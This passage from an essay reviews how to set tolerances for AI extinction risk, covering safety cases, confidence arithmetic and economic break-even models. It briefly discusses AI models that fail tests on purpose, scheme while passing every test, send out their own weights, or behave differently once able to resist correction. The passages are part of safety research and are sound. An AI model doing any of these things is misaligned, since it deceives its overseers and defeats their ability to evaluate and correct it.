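None of these researchers would let companies make the final decision on risk thresholds. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators more legitimate and better motivated than companies, because much of the harm would fall on people outside the company. Campos and colleagues want regulators to set the risk tolerance through a democratic process. Until that happens, they say, each developer should document its own tolerance, consult the public and justify any large departure from the norms of other industries. Caputo and colleagues would leave the decision to governments and public deliberation. Raman and colleagues also object to leaving it to industry alone, and point out that damage a rich country could withstand might be catastrophic for a poorer one.

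The agreement among these works is not fully independent, because Jonas Schuett co-wrote three of them, and Siméon Campos and Henry Papadatos contributed to the Oxford proposal as well as their own. The survey reached many more people, and its respondents disagreed most strongly with the statement that companies alone should set thresholds (−1.43). They also leaned against letting governments alone set them (−0.42), and preferred panels that include governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people (1.08).

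They favored input from academics (1.43) more than input from the public (0.66), and some worried that the public lacks the technical knowledge to contribute. That concern is a good reason to let experts estimate the probability, but a weaker reason to let them decide how much risk to tolerate, since that depends on how people value what they could lose.

Even a government with a strong democratic mandate would struggle to set a tolerance for extinction risk. Koessler and colleagues note that a threshold for AI may have to cover harm anywhere in the world, because companies offer their systems globally. A national regulator would then be choosing a level of risk for billions of people who cannot vote there and have not consented to it.

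## How confident a safety case must be

A regulator that had chosen a risk tolerance would still need to know whether a given AI system met it. In several industries, the developer has to make a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The UK formally introduced safety cases in 1965, for the nuclear industry (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*). Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since included safety cases in their safety policies.

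### From the claim to the evidence

Engineers usually draw a safety case as a tree. The claim that the developer wants others to accept is at the top. An argument breaks that claim into narrower claims that together imply it, and further arguments break those down until evidence can directly support each remaining claim.

For example, a developer might claim that its model will not cause a catastrophe. A narrower claim supporting this one might be that the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, will stay on the company's computers. That in turn depends on the claims that outsiders will not steal the weights and that the model will not send them out itself. The supporting evidence might include the results of a simulated break-in.

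*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) links this structure to a risk threshold. It defines a safety case for AI as an argument that the estimated probability of a catastrophe during a set period of use is below an acceptable level, for example 0.1%. The developer specifies the severity, perhaps thousands of deaths, and the acceptable probability should be lower for worse outcomes. It should be much lower for total human disempowerment, though the paper doesn't specify how low.

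The 0.1% figure is only an illustration, and it would be a lenient limit. If 20 models each had a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe every year, and the risks were independent, the cumulative risk over ten years would be 18%.

Clymer and colleagues sort the arguments a developer could use in a safety case into four kinds, illustrated by reasons to believe a robber will not steal a diamond. The robber might be an infant (inability), might be in jail (control), or might simply not steal (trustworthiness). Or the head of the security service might vouch for the diamond's safety (deference), and a credible AI adviser could play that role for other AI systems. They expect developers to move through these arguments in order as models become more capable. They rated a range of examples for practicality, strength and usefulness with very powerful systems, and none received the highest rating on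 all three.

A developer can also attach a probability to each claim and combine them into an overall estimate. The obvious method treats every copy of a model as an independent risk, so that with n copies the total is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Clymer and colleagues reject this because a developer that caught one copy attempting something catastrophic would react. Suppose it would withdraw all its systems at once. If there is an attempt, the probability that one succeeds before the developer catches any is then

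P(succeeds) / [P(succeeds) + P(caught)].

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and a 99% chance of detection, the result is 1%, however many copies are running. The developer multiplies this 1% by the probability that any copy makes an attempt. The formula still assumes that attempts are independent, but Clymer and colleagues point out that a system could learn from undetected failures.

### Two different probabilities

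If a safety case concludes that the probability of catastrophe is below one in a million, readers also need to know how likely that conclusion is to be true. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a weather forecast. If a forecaster predicts sun all day tomorrow, and past forecasts of this kind have been wrong one time in 20, we can have 95% confidence in the forecast. A forecaster who gave a 70% chance of sun could be more or less reliable than this one.

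A developer can gain confidence in a safety case by making a weaker claim about the risk. For example, it will be more confident that the risk is below 1% than that there is no risk at all. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007) argued in *Confidence* that engineers should quantify their confidence as well as the risk.

Researchers in software reliability, among them Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, have worked on how to combine the two conservatively. Suppose an expert has confidence 1 − x that the probability of failure is at most y. If the claim is true, the probability of failure is y at worst. If it is false, which has probability x, the claim sets no limit on the probability of failure, so the cautious assumption is that the system will certainly fail. The overall probability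 can therefore be as high as

(1 − x) × y + x × 1 = x + y − xy.

If a safety case gives 95% confidence that the probability of catastrophe is below one in a million, the overall probability could still be as high as about 5%. Tightening the claim to one in a billion at the same confidence would barely change that figure, because nearly all of it comes from the 5% chance that the claim is wrong.

| Confidence in "below one in a million" | Highest probability of failure compatible with it |
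|---|---|
| 95% | About 5% |
| 99% | About 1% |
| 99.99% | About 1 in 10,000 |
| 99.9999% | About 1 in 500,000 |

This is a worst case, and often a very pessimistic one. If a developer wrongly believes the risk is below one in a million, the true risk may still be only two in a million. In ordinary engineering, testing also rules out the worst possibilities, since a system certain to fail would fail its first trial. After 1,000 independent trials without a failure, the worst case for a developer who started with 95% confidence falls from 5% to about 1 in 50,000 per trial. But testing would lower the worst case very little if most of the 5% was the chance that the model is a schemer that passes every test.

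In *Probing the Improbable* (2010), Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg gave a less extreme formula. They were considering whether the Large Hadron Collider, a particle collider at CERN, might destroy the world. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument for safety is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a sound case shows a risk of one in a million, the case is 99% likely to be sound, and the risk is 1% if it is not. The total is

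0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0001,

or about 1 in 10,000. This is 100 times the risk stated in the case. If the developer improved the stated risk to one in a billion, the total would barely change, but if further checking raised the chance of soundness to 99.9%, the total would fall to about 1 in 90,000.

The hard part is estimating the risk if the safety argument is unsound. An unsound argument can still have a true conclusion, and there were several separate reasons to expect that colliders would not cause a disaster. For an AI system far more capable than any before it, people's estimates of the risk without a good safety argument differ by several orders of magnitude.

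Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, apply the same rule of probability to aircraft software, to which regulators assign no failure rate. Good development gives engineers some confidence, c, that the software has no faults at all. Fault-free software never fails, however long it runs. If faulty software fails with probability q on each flight, the probability of surviving n flights is

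c + (1 − c)(1 − q)ⁿ.

Only the second term shrinks as the number of flights grows, so with 99% confidence that there are no faults, the cumulative risk over any number of flights is at most 1%.

A similar argument could apply to AI. If developers could be 99% confident that a model had no misaligned aims, and would not acquire any, the cumulative risk of scheming would stay below 1% for as long as people used it. That would be much better than a risk that compounds every year. But there would still be a 1% chance of harm that might be irreversible, and it is harder to check that a model has no misaligned aims than to check that a system has no faults, because nobody writes a full specification of the aims a general-purpose model should have.

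### Defeaters and the arithmetic of doubt

Barrett and colleagues assessed confidence using Assurance 2.0, a method developed by Robin Bloomfield and the computer scientist John Rushby. Its users first build a positive case, in which evidence supports the top-level claim through logically valid steps. They then look for defeaters, which are doubts that would undermine a step if correct. Finally, they record the doubts that remain and judge whether they are small enough to accept.

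Imagine a developer who claims that a model cannot carry out a dangerous task, on the evidence that it failed a test. A defeater can attack this in three ways:

- It can rebut the claim, for example if another tester gets the model to do the task.
- It can undermine the evidence, for example if the scoring program had a fault.
- It can undercut the inference from one to the other. The model may have failed on purpose, in which case an accurate test result says little about its ability.

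Until someone resolves a defeater, the claim it casts doubt on counts as unsupported, and so does every claim that depends on that one. Outsiders are often better at finding defeaters because they don't start from the belief that the system is safe. Barrett and colleagues mention a missile defence system in which external reviewers found a risk of accidental launch.

Assurance 2.0 also involves judging how much a piece of evidence adds to confidence in a claim. If experts were 90% sure of a claim before a test and 91% sure afterwards, the claim is probable but the test added very little. A second test adds most when it differs from the first and its result would be surprising if the claim were false.

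The method can then combine confidence in the individual parts into confidence in the whole. If every part is necessary and the doubts about them are independent, the user multiplies the probabilities. A more cautious version adds up the doubts and subtracts the total from 100%. Barrett and colleagues applied both versions to a fragment of a safety case about cyberattacks, which had seven components: three pieces of evidence, an assumption about the relevance of each, and an assumption linking them. With illustrative figures of 60%, 90% and 80% for the evidence, multiplication gave an overall confidence of 20%. The cautious version gave zero because the doubts added up to more than 100%.

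For the fragment to reach 95%, each of its seven components would need about 99.3%, since 0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95. A full safety case is much larger. With 100 components, each would need about 99.95%.

Under this arithmetic, a developer who adds a relevant claim that others forgot will lower the calculated confidence, even though the case has become more thorough. Assurance 2.0 lets users raise the figure by hand to compensate, which Barrett and colleagues consider subjective. They suggest more structured ways to choose the inputs, including a panel of language models that act as experts and revise their estimates over several rounds. This makes the procedure easier to repeat, but the estimates could still be wrong each time.

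Engineers who work with safety cases are sceptical of such numbers. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom 13 viewed quantified confidence negatively and one viewed it positively. Even Bloomfield and Rushby say that the absolute values mean little, and recommend using them to compare versions of an argument or to find its weakest parts. That use is sensible, but it does not help much with a risk threshold, because a regulator comparing a system with a tolerance needs the absolute value.

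### A trial at a fictional robotics firm

Safety cases for AI have rarely started from a stated probability. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) presents one that does, drafted over a 12-week trial. It concerns an imaginary firm, RobotCorp, which makes robots that share a workspace with people. RobotCorp wants an AI coding agent based on Google's Gemini 2.5 to write the robots' software.

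The top-level claim is that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over the next three months. Unacceptable harm means a loss of more than $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty, counted over the lifetime of the products made with the agent. The team then divided the 1 in 10,000 equally at each step:

| Source of harm | Highest probability over three months |
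|---|---|
| All sources | 1 in 10,000 |
| Human malice | 1 in 20,000 |
| No human malice | 1 in 20,000 |
| Of which the agent's mistakes | 1 in 40,000 |
| Of which scheming by the agent | 1 in 40,000 |

The branches add up to the total risk because each scenario belongs to exactly one branch, according to its main cause. The team concentrated on scheming and left malice and mistakes to separate safety cases. If the firm renewed the claim every quarter, its limit for scheming would be about 1 in 10,000 per year.

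Scheming divides again into harm that reaches people through the robots' code and harm the agent does directly to the firm's own systems. The draft says that nobody has yet divided the 1 in 40,000 between them, but then assigns all of it to the code branch, which leaves nothing for the other. One benefit of writing the numbers down is that readers can check whether they add up and catch slips like this one, which would be easy to correct.

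Three arguments support the code branch: that the agent lacks the ability to scheme, that the firm would catch harmful code, and that the robots would be physically safe even if they ran it. Barrett and colleagues write that they have yet to justify the step from these arguments to 1 in 40,000. They also record, as an open defeater against the top-level claim, that they neither derived the 1 in 10,000 figure nor assessed confidence. The case was too immature for a confidence assessment, with most of its evidence still to be gathered, so they changed the decision it was meant to support from whether to use the agent to whether to fund further work.

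They rate this defeater as moderate. That seems fair for a decision about funding, but the defeater would be serious if the firm were deciding whether to use the agent, because every figure in the table comes from dividing the top one. The missing confidence would also matter a great deal. Suppose RobotCorp wanted the conservative bound for scheming to stay below 1 in 40,000, and could support a claim of 1 in 80,000. Its doubt about that claim could then be no more than 1 in 80,000, so it would need 99.99875% confidence.

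The trial also shows that a safety case may be of little use outside its original setting. The team began with a published case in which Google DeepMind argued that its model could not cause severe harm by scheming. That case covered only use inside Google, and its reviewers took "severe" to mean more than $1 billion, 100 times RobotCorp's limit. Customers who build a model into their own products therefore have to make much of the argument themselves. Barrett and colleagues want AI developers to supply safety cases that customers can build on, as component suppliers do in other safety-critical industries.

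### Departures from established practice

Feakins and colleagues, who study safety assurance at the University of York, argue that most safety cases for AI differ too much from those in older industries to claim the same authority. They object mainly to the timing. In aerospace, engineers start a safety case early in development and maintain it until the last aircraft retires. An aircraft is safe because of decisions made throughout its design, and test flights are only part of the evidence. Researchers working on AI safety cases have mostly asked whether a finished model is safe to release, so a safety case can amount to the developer saying it looked for dangerous behaviour and found none.

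Clymer and colleagues do concentrate on deployment decisions, though they say their framework could also cover training and want auditors to keep checking a case after release. The objection is especially strong for scheming, because evidence about why a developer chose one training method over another does not depend on how the finished model behaves in tests. But such evidence may add less confidence than it does in aviation, because aircraft engineers understand well which design decisions prevent which failures, while AI developers often cannot explain why training produced a particular behaviour.

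The York researchers also dispute Clymer and colleagues' proposal to put AI systems "on trial", in which outside experts would prepare a "risk case" arguing that the system is dangerous, for regulators to read alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues respond that the originators of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases, and that authorities including the UK's Ministry of Defence considered and rejected them. This history is a weak reason to reject the proposal for AI, because earlier industries did not have to assess machines that might deceive their assessors. A well-funded opponent would also be a useful source of defeaters.

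They also warn more broadly against "paper safety", in which a developer writes a safety case to justify a decision it has already made. Ziosi and colleagues likewise find that new safety practices for frontier AI often depart from established risk management. The robotics trial came closer to established practice, because work on the safety case led the team to redesign the system and then to change the decision, as engineers would expect.

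### What a claim about extinction would need

Suppose a regulator will tolerate a 1 in 100 million chance per year that a model causes human extinction. A developer might reserve half of this for the risk that remains if its safety case is sound, and half for the possibility that the case is unsound. The formula from Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg then gives the doubt that the developer can afford:

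| Yearly risk of extinction if the case is unsound | Highest acceptable chance that the case is unsound |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 200 million |
| 10% | 1 in 20 million |
| 1% | 1 in 2 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 200 |

The bottom row looks achievable. It applies when a system would very probably be harmless even if its safety case were worthless, as many weak systems would be. Even without a good safety case, people can be extremely confident that a chess program will not end humanity. Clymer and colleagues consider a catastrophe from GPT-2, a language model from 2019, unlikely for the same kind of reason. But the developer also has to justify the figure in the left-hand column, and the argument for that figure could itself be unsound.

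For systems that might be capable of causing extinction, the upper rows are more relevant, and current methods fall far short of them. Barrett and colleagues' seven-component fragment would need 99.3% confidence in each part to reach 95% overall. Limiting the total doubt to 1 in 2 million would require a doubt of no more than 1 in 14 million in each part. At this level, even mistakes that engineers would usually ignore matter, such as a fault in the software that scored the tests, or an assumption that every expert shares and nobody has examined.

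Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, doubts that a specific target makes sense for alignment. Aviation's one-in-a-billion target depends on records of past failures, a clear list of what can fail, and fairly stable conditions, and alignment has none of these. People can use a general-purpose model in effectively unlimited situations, so no finite set of tests can provide comprehensive assurance. Navaie would keep only the principle behind the aviation target, that evidence should be more stringent the more severe and less reversible the possible harm is.

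Having someone else check the work takes little effort and can increase confidence in it, but alignment researchers seem to do this rarely. In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, Navaie found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its main result. The sample is tiny and only one person coded the papers, but the 95% confidence interval for the share citing such a check reached only 28%. Nine of the ten papers discussed their limitations openly.

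Barrett and colleagues also tried their method on the argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They reduced it to four claims, all of which must be true: current techniques can produce superintelligence, such a system would not be aligned with human survival, it would overpower human oversight, and the first lethal failure would be final. They suspected that nobody could dismiss all the significant defeaters, partly because the system does not exist and has no close predecessor. When regulators license a reactor or aircraft design that nobody has built, they can compare it with earlier ones.

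The probabilities of the four claims in this argument also multiply. If each claim has an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is only 41%. But even if each had only a 10% chance, the chance that all four are true would be 1 in 10,000. If that probability applies to a single year, it is 10,000 times the tolerance of 1 in 100 million. To bring the product down to that tolerance by doubting all four claims equally, a developer would have to give each a probability of 1% or less.

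Barrett and colleagues suggest that when uncertainty is this great, people should make decisions in ways that improve their understanding, for example by deploying a system gradually. Gradual deployment provides evidence about small failures and gives people time to correct them, but a model might behave differently once it had enough power to resist correction. Barrett and colleagues also think extreme confidence would require both a design that makes disaster unlikely and strong, independent layers of defence.

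No existing evidence could support a claim that the risk of an AI system causing extinction, if it is capable of doing so, is as low as 1 in 100 million per year. A regulator who insisted on that limit would have to refuse every such system until the science improved. Approving one anyway would mean accepting a risk that depends mainly on the chance that the safety case is wrong.

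## Weighing extinction risk against the benefits of AI

If a regulator refused every AI system that might be capable of causing extinction, people would also lose any benefits those systems could have brought. Risk tolerances derived from reactors and asteroids mostly leave out this loss. Economists include it when they estimate the break-even risk, the probability of extinction at which a technology's expected benefits equal its expected harm. Their estimates range from almost zero to above 90%, but most are far higher than 1 in 100 million.

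### A simple break-even calculation

Suppose that advanced AI offers the average person an expected benefit worth B dollars over a lifetime, and that a life is worth V dollars. The break-even risk of extinction is then

p = B / V.

US government agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety policy. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, calculates that avoiding a 1% risk of death is therefore worth $100,000 per person, more than annual US GDP per person. By the same reasoning, people who expected to gain $100,000 each from AI should accept a risk of death of up to 1%.

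The break-even risk depends on the value assigned to a life. The economist Joshua Gans reports that a colleague, Judy Chevalier, derived a value of about $750,000 from what society spends on defence against asteroids. With that figure and the same benefit, the break-even risk rises to 13%.

If a life is valued at $10 million, a 1 in 100 million risk of extinction costs each person 10 cents. A regulator who used this method to set that risk as the yearly limit would have to believe that a year of advanced AI is worth only about 10 cents to each person. Anyone who defends such a strict limit therefore needs another argument, perhaps about future generations or about who has the right to impose the risk.

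The calculation is too simple in at least two ways. Its $10 million figure reflects what people will pay to avoid small risks, but hardly anyone would accept certain death for that sum. The calculation also treats every extra dollar as equally valuable, although money matters less to people as they get richer.

### Jones's model of growth and extinction

The economist Charles Jones dealt with the declining value of money in *The AI Dilemma* (2024), which he first released as a working paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023). His model measures a person's well-being in a year, or utility, from their consumption c:

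u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1 − γ), or ū + log c if γ = 1.

Death has a utility of zero, and the constant ū makes life better than death. The curvature, γ, determines how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility, without limit. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and utility can never exceed ū.

Jones set ū using the value that Americans place on their lives. A year of life is worth about $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption. If today's consumption is set to 1 and γ is 2, ū is 7. People today then have a utility of 6 and the upper limit is 7, so even infinite wealth could raise the utility of a year of life by only a sixth.

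In the first version of the model, each year of running AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of extinction. A year of life is initially worth six years of consumption, so the risk is equivalent to losing 6% of consumption. This is less than the 10% gain, so running the AI is worthwhile at first. But life becomes more valuable as people get richer, and they should stop running the AI once a year of life is worth ten years of consumption.

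With γ = 1, people should stop after 40 years. By then, consumption has grown 55-fold and the cumulative risk is 1 − e^(−0.4), or about 33%. With γ = 2, they should stop after four and a half years, at a cumulative risk of 4%, and with γ = 3, at a cumulative risk of 2%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the first year's expected loss is 12% and its gain is 10%, so they should never start. Jones made up both yearly risks to illustrate the trade-off.

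The second version has a single risk of extinction at the moment people adopt the AI. If they survive, consumption grows by 10% a year instead of 2%. For γ = 2, total welfare is proportional to

7/r − 1/(r + g),

where g is the growth rate and r is the rate at which the future loses weight. Jones sets r at 2%, which combines a discount rate of 1%, net of births, with a death rate of 1%. Welfare is then 325 without AI and about 341.7 with it. The break-even risk is

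1 − 325/341.7 ≈ 4.9%.

Jones also considered an AI that halves the death rate, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200, and one that makes consumption infinite at once:

| Curvature (γ) | 10% growth | 10% growth, lives twice as long | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, lives twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
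| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

Above a curvature of 1, longer lives matter much more than wealth, because extra consumption quickly loses its value while an extra year of life directly offsets the chance of losing years to extinction. Most of the tolerance for extinction risk in these cases therefore comes from hopes for medical progress, which justify the risk only if no safer technology could bring the same progress.

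The model also implies that people with different incomes would disagree about how much risk to accept. With γ = 2, someone who consumes half the US average should accept a risk of up to 4% for a year of 10% growth, while someone who consumes twice the average should accept only 0.8%. In a set of slides, Jones (2025) suggests that entrepreneurs may not be very risk averse, so those who decide whether to build an AI system may accept more risk than those who would bear it.

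### A much stricter planner

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask a similar question about a benevolent planner, an imaginary decision-maker who maximises everyone's welfare. If an AI takes over and shares human aims, the economy grows at up to 40% a year. If it is misaligned, everyone dies at once. With growth of 30%, the planner would tolerate these probabilities of extinction:

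| Curvature | Discount rate 0.2% | 1% | 3% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 69% | 45% | 34% |
| 1.5 | 0.08% | 0.22% | 0.28% | 0.28% |
| 2 | 0.0002% | 0.0007% | 0.0012% | 0.0013% |

Growiec and Prettner consider a curvature of 1.5 and a discount rate of 3% realistic, which gives a tolerance of 0.28% (misprinted in one passage as 0.0028%). With a curvature of 2, the tolerance is about 1 in 87,000, roughly 4,000 times lower than Jones's 4.9%, even though AI brings faster growth.

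Most of this gap comes from the value assigned to life. Growiec and Prettner set utility to zero at subsistence, the least a person needs to stay alive. Their tolerances imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that amount, so someone who spends $47,000 a year could survive on $1. With a curvature of 1.5, this makes a year of life worth about 430 times a year's consumption, compared with six times in Jones's paper. Using Jones's value in their formula raises the tolerance from 0.28% to about 16% with a curvature of 1.5, and gives about 8% with a curvature of 2. Their conclusion that a planner with realistic risk aversion would reject AI unless it was almost completely safe therefore depends on an implausibly high value of life.

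### How discounting changes the answer

A discount rate reduces the weight of future welfare by a fixed percentage each year. At 3%, welfare 196 years from now has e^(−0.03 × 196), or 0.28%, of its present weight. Growiec and Prettner's planner would accept a 0.28% chance of immediate extinction, so it would also accept certain extinction if it came at least 196 years after the AI took over. At 1%, extinction would have to come at least 613 years after the takeover.

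Greater patience can either raise or lower the risk of immediate extinction that a planner would accept. Growiec and Prettner write that a more patient planner would accept more risk, but in their results this holds consistently only when the curvature is 1 or less. With a curvature of 1.5, reducing the discount rate from 3% to 0.2% lowers the tolerated risk from 0.28% to 0.08%. When utility has a ceiling, ordinary growth will eventually bring people close to it, so a patient planner gains little from AI getting them there sooner but would lose the whole future to extinction.

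Longer lives change the effect of a lower discount rate. Jones lowered his rate, net of births, from 1% to −0.45% for an AI that makes consumption infinite. With γ = 2, the highest acceptable extinction risk fell from 7.1% to 3.1% if lives stayed the same length, but rose from 30% to 91% if AI doubled them. Fewer deaths with an unchanged birth rate make the population grow faster forever, and a patient planner gives the additional people enormous weight. In a simpler example with a constant number of births, Jones found that doubling lifespans would justify a risk of up to 50%. Few people who care about future generations would accept even that, so these results give more reason to doubt the welfare function than to accept the risk.

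### Whether extinction has a finite price

All these calculations assume that some finite benefit could compensate for a chance of extinction. Someone who thinks extinction is infinitely bad, or that nobody may impose the risk without consent, would reject the whole approach.

Jones himself raises a milder objection. His model treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, since each person faces the same risk. Many people think the extinction risk is worse. Growiec and Prettner add an evolutionary reason to be more averse to shared risks, because survivors can have children after individual deaths, but no one is left to do so if the whole population dies at once.

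An economist can respond by counting extinction as worse than the individual deaths combined. If it is ten times as bad, Jones's 4.9% falls to about 0.5%. To lower it to 1 in 100 million, extinction would have to be nearly 5 million times as bad. That view is coherent, but anyone who holds it should explain why extinction is so much worse than the deaths.

### Whether present people may gamble with the future

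The most obvious source is the loss of future generations. In the simple calculation, counting 10¹⁶ future lives equally with present ones would lower the break-even risk from 1% to 1 in 125 million. This assumes that only people now alive benefit. If later generations benefit too, both the benefits and the losses grow. In the first version of Jones's model, they grow in proportion, so the tolerable risk does not change.

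Sharing the benefits of AI addresses the arithmetic objection better than the moral one. People alive today would be taking a risk on behalf of descendants who cannot refuse it and who will never exist if it ends in extinction. Defenders of taking the risk can reply that refusing AI also imposes a choice on those descendants, who might be poorer and die younger as a result. But if those descendants existed, they could still decide to build AI.

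### Whether the benefits could come later

The break-even risk comes from comparing adopting AI now with never adopting it, and Jones acknowledges that it may be better to wait until the risk is lower. In the version of his model with γ = 2, 10% growth and no change in lifespans, if the risk today is 5%, waiting ten years would be worthwhile if it brought the risk below about 4.1%. People lose little by waiting because the economy continues to grow in the meantime and they miss only ten years of faster growth.

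If AI would also halve the death rate, a ten-year wait is not worthwhile even if it removes the 5% extinction risk. In each year of waiting, 0.5% of people die whom AI would have saved. Over ten years that is about 5% of people, as many as the extinction risk would kill on average. This is the best economic argument for building AI quickly, but it depends on AI delivering an enormous medical advance almost at once, and on treating those deaths as equivalent to a 5% chance of everyone dying.

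Another reason to wait is that a society can still build AI later but cannot undo extinction. According to Jones's 2025 paper, Acemoglu and Lensman show that delaying a transformative technology can be optimal if its harms are irreversible. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, an online commentary that extends Jones's model to pauses, corrected an error in its code in August 2025 and now finds that some pause is optimal in certain cases.

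A delay is useful only if people spend the time reducing the risk and their rivals wait too. Growiec and Prettner doubt that countries could coordinate a pause, since one country's pause would fail if others continued. If a global pause is impossible, a developer can still spend more on safety. Jones estimates that spending at least 1% of GDP each year to reduce AI's existential risk is justified in most of the cases he considered, even without giving any weight to future generations. A risk below the break-even level can therefore still be too high if people could reduce it at a reasonable cost.

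### AI and other extinction risks

AI might also lower the risk of extinction from other causes. Growiec and Prettner suggest that it could design vaccines, enforce nuclear disarmament or help people settle other planets. If so, refusing AI is dangerous too, and a one-off risk from AI could be worth taking to remove a risk that people would otherwise face forever. For example, if the risk of extinction from other causes is 1 in 10,000 per year, eliminating it would avoid a risk of about 1% over a century and about 10% over a thousand years.

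A similar argument supports moving faster. According to Jones, Aschenbrenner and Trammell suggest that humanity may be in a "time of perils", advanced enough to face grave dangers but not yet rich enough to spend enough on preventing them. Faster growth might shorten this period.

Growiec and Prettner reply that AI could just as well increase the other risks, by designing pathogens or making nuclear escalation more likely. They also consider the danger from misaligned AI to be several orders of magnitude greater than the dangers AI might remove. Someone who shares LeCun's view that the danger from AI is negligible would reach the opposite conclusion.

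Even if AI could remove every other extinction risk, a short delay would add little risk from those other causes. Growiec and Prettner report that users of Metaculus, a forecasting website, put the chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5%, of which AI accounts for about three percentage points. The other two points amount to about 0.3% per decade. Considering extinction risk alone, waiting ten years would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk from AI by more than 0.3 percentage points. A delay of centuries would be much harder to justify.

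### What risk the public would accept

Economists infer people's tolerance for risk from their other choices, but researchers can also ask about it directly. Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, describes a survey of 933 Australians that he helped run. Half would not accept a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer. In Jones's model, the extra 20 years alone would justify a risk of about 9%, assuming γ = 2 and a starting life expectancy of 100.

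Eighty per cent of respondents would also support delaying advanced AI by ten years to reduce the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority would support even a 50-year delay. Under Jones's model, the ten-year delay would be worthwhile if AI does not lengthen lives, since reducing the risk to 4.1% would be enough, but not if AI halves the death rate.

Noetel also reports that 94% expect AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, where the risk of death is 1 in 30 million per flight. This shows a clear demand for safety, but it does not establish how much extinction risk people would accept.

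The survey covered one country and asked about catastrophe, which need not mean extinction. People also find small probabilities hard to judge, and someone who rejects a 1% risk may not have considered whether they would accept 0.01%. The survey is still useful evidence against the higher tolerances. If half of respondents refuse a 1% risk even when the benefits include 20 more years of life, a government could hardly claim public support for the 33% risk that Jones's model allows at its lowest curvature.

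## The argument that no tolerance above zero makes sense

Some people hold that every risk of extinction is too high, so there is no number to choose. Someone who refuses a 1% risk may not hold this view, because they might accept a smaller risk. Stuart Russell came close to rejecting every risk when he said that the acceptable level would presumably be zero, although he has also proposed figures above zero.

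People give at least four arguments for tolerating no risk above zero, and they often combine them: a risk taken often enough ends in disaster, extinction is infinitely bad, nobody knows the probability, and nobody may risk other people's lives without their consent. *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (Taleb, Read and colleagues, 2014) moves between the first three within a few pages. Only the argument from infinite harm, if it succeeded, would make every tolerance above zero meaningless, and it would make a tolerance of zero meaningless too. The argument from repetition rules out only a constant yearly limit that applies forever. Not knowing the probability makes it hard to show that a system meets a limit, and the argument from consent is mainly an objection to who sets the limit.

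Supporters of a ban on superintelligence do not need any of these arguments. *The Problem* (2024), a statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes human extinction as the "expected outcome" of building superintelligence with anything like current methods. Anyone who believes that can accept a tolerance above zero and still support a ban, because they would think the risk exceeds any tolerance regulators might plausibly choose.

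### A risk taken again and again

The argument from repetition has four steps:

1. If a risk of extinction is acceptable once, a similar risk will be acceptable next time.
2. People will go on facing such choices indefinitely.
3. Accepting the risk every time leads almost certainly to extinction.
4. Near-certain extinction is unacceptable, so people should not accept the risk even once.

With a constant 1% risk of ruin each year, the chance of surviving a century is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, and the chance of surviving a thousand years is about 1 in 23,000. Taleb and colleagues write that anyone who keeps accepting a tiny "one-off" risk of ruin will "eventually go bust with probability 1". They conclude that people must treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if it were inevitable.

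An essay on the online forum LessWrong, *On extinction risk over time and AI*, compares the situation to playing Russian roulette a hundred times for a million dollars a round. With one bullet in six chambers, the chance of surviving all hundred rounds is about 1 in 83 million. It also argues that people must draw the line now, because anyone who agrees to draw it later can be persuaded to postpone it again.

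This reasoning assumes that the risk does not fall quickly enough. In general, the chance of surviving forever stays above zero if each year's risk is below 100% and the yearly risks add up to a finite total. The cumulative risk, which is the probability of extinction at some point in the whole period, therefore depends on how the yearly risk changes:

| Yearly risk of extinction | Over 100 years | Over 1,000 years | With no end date |
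|---|---|---|---|
| 1% every year | 63% | 99.996% | Certain |
| 1% in year one, 1/2% in year two, 1/3% in year three, and so on | 5% | 7% | Certain |
| 1% in year one, then halving every year | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 1 in 100 million every year | 1 in a million | 1 in 100,000 | Certain |

Even where extinction is eventually certain, it may be too far off to matter. In the second row, the chance of surviving a billion years, roughly the time the Earth has left, is 81%. In the last row, that chance is only about 1 in 22,000, but the natural risk from asteroids, which people would face anyway, may be nearly as high as the artificial risk in that row.

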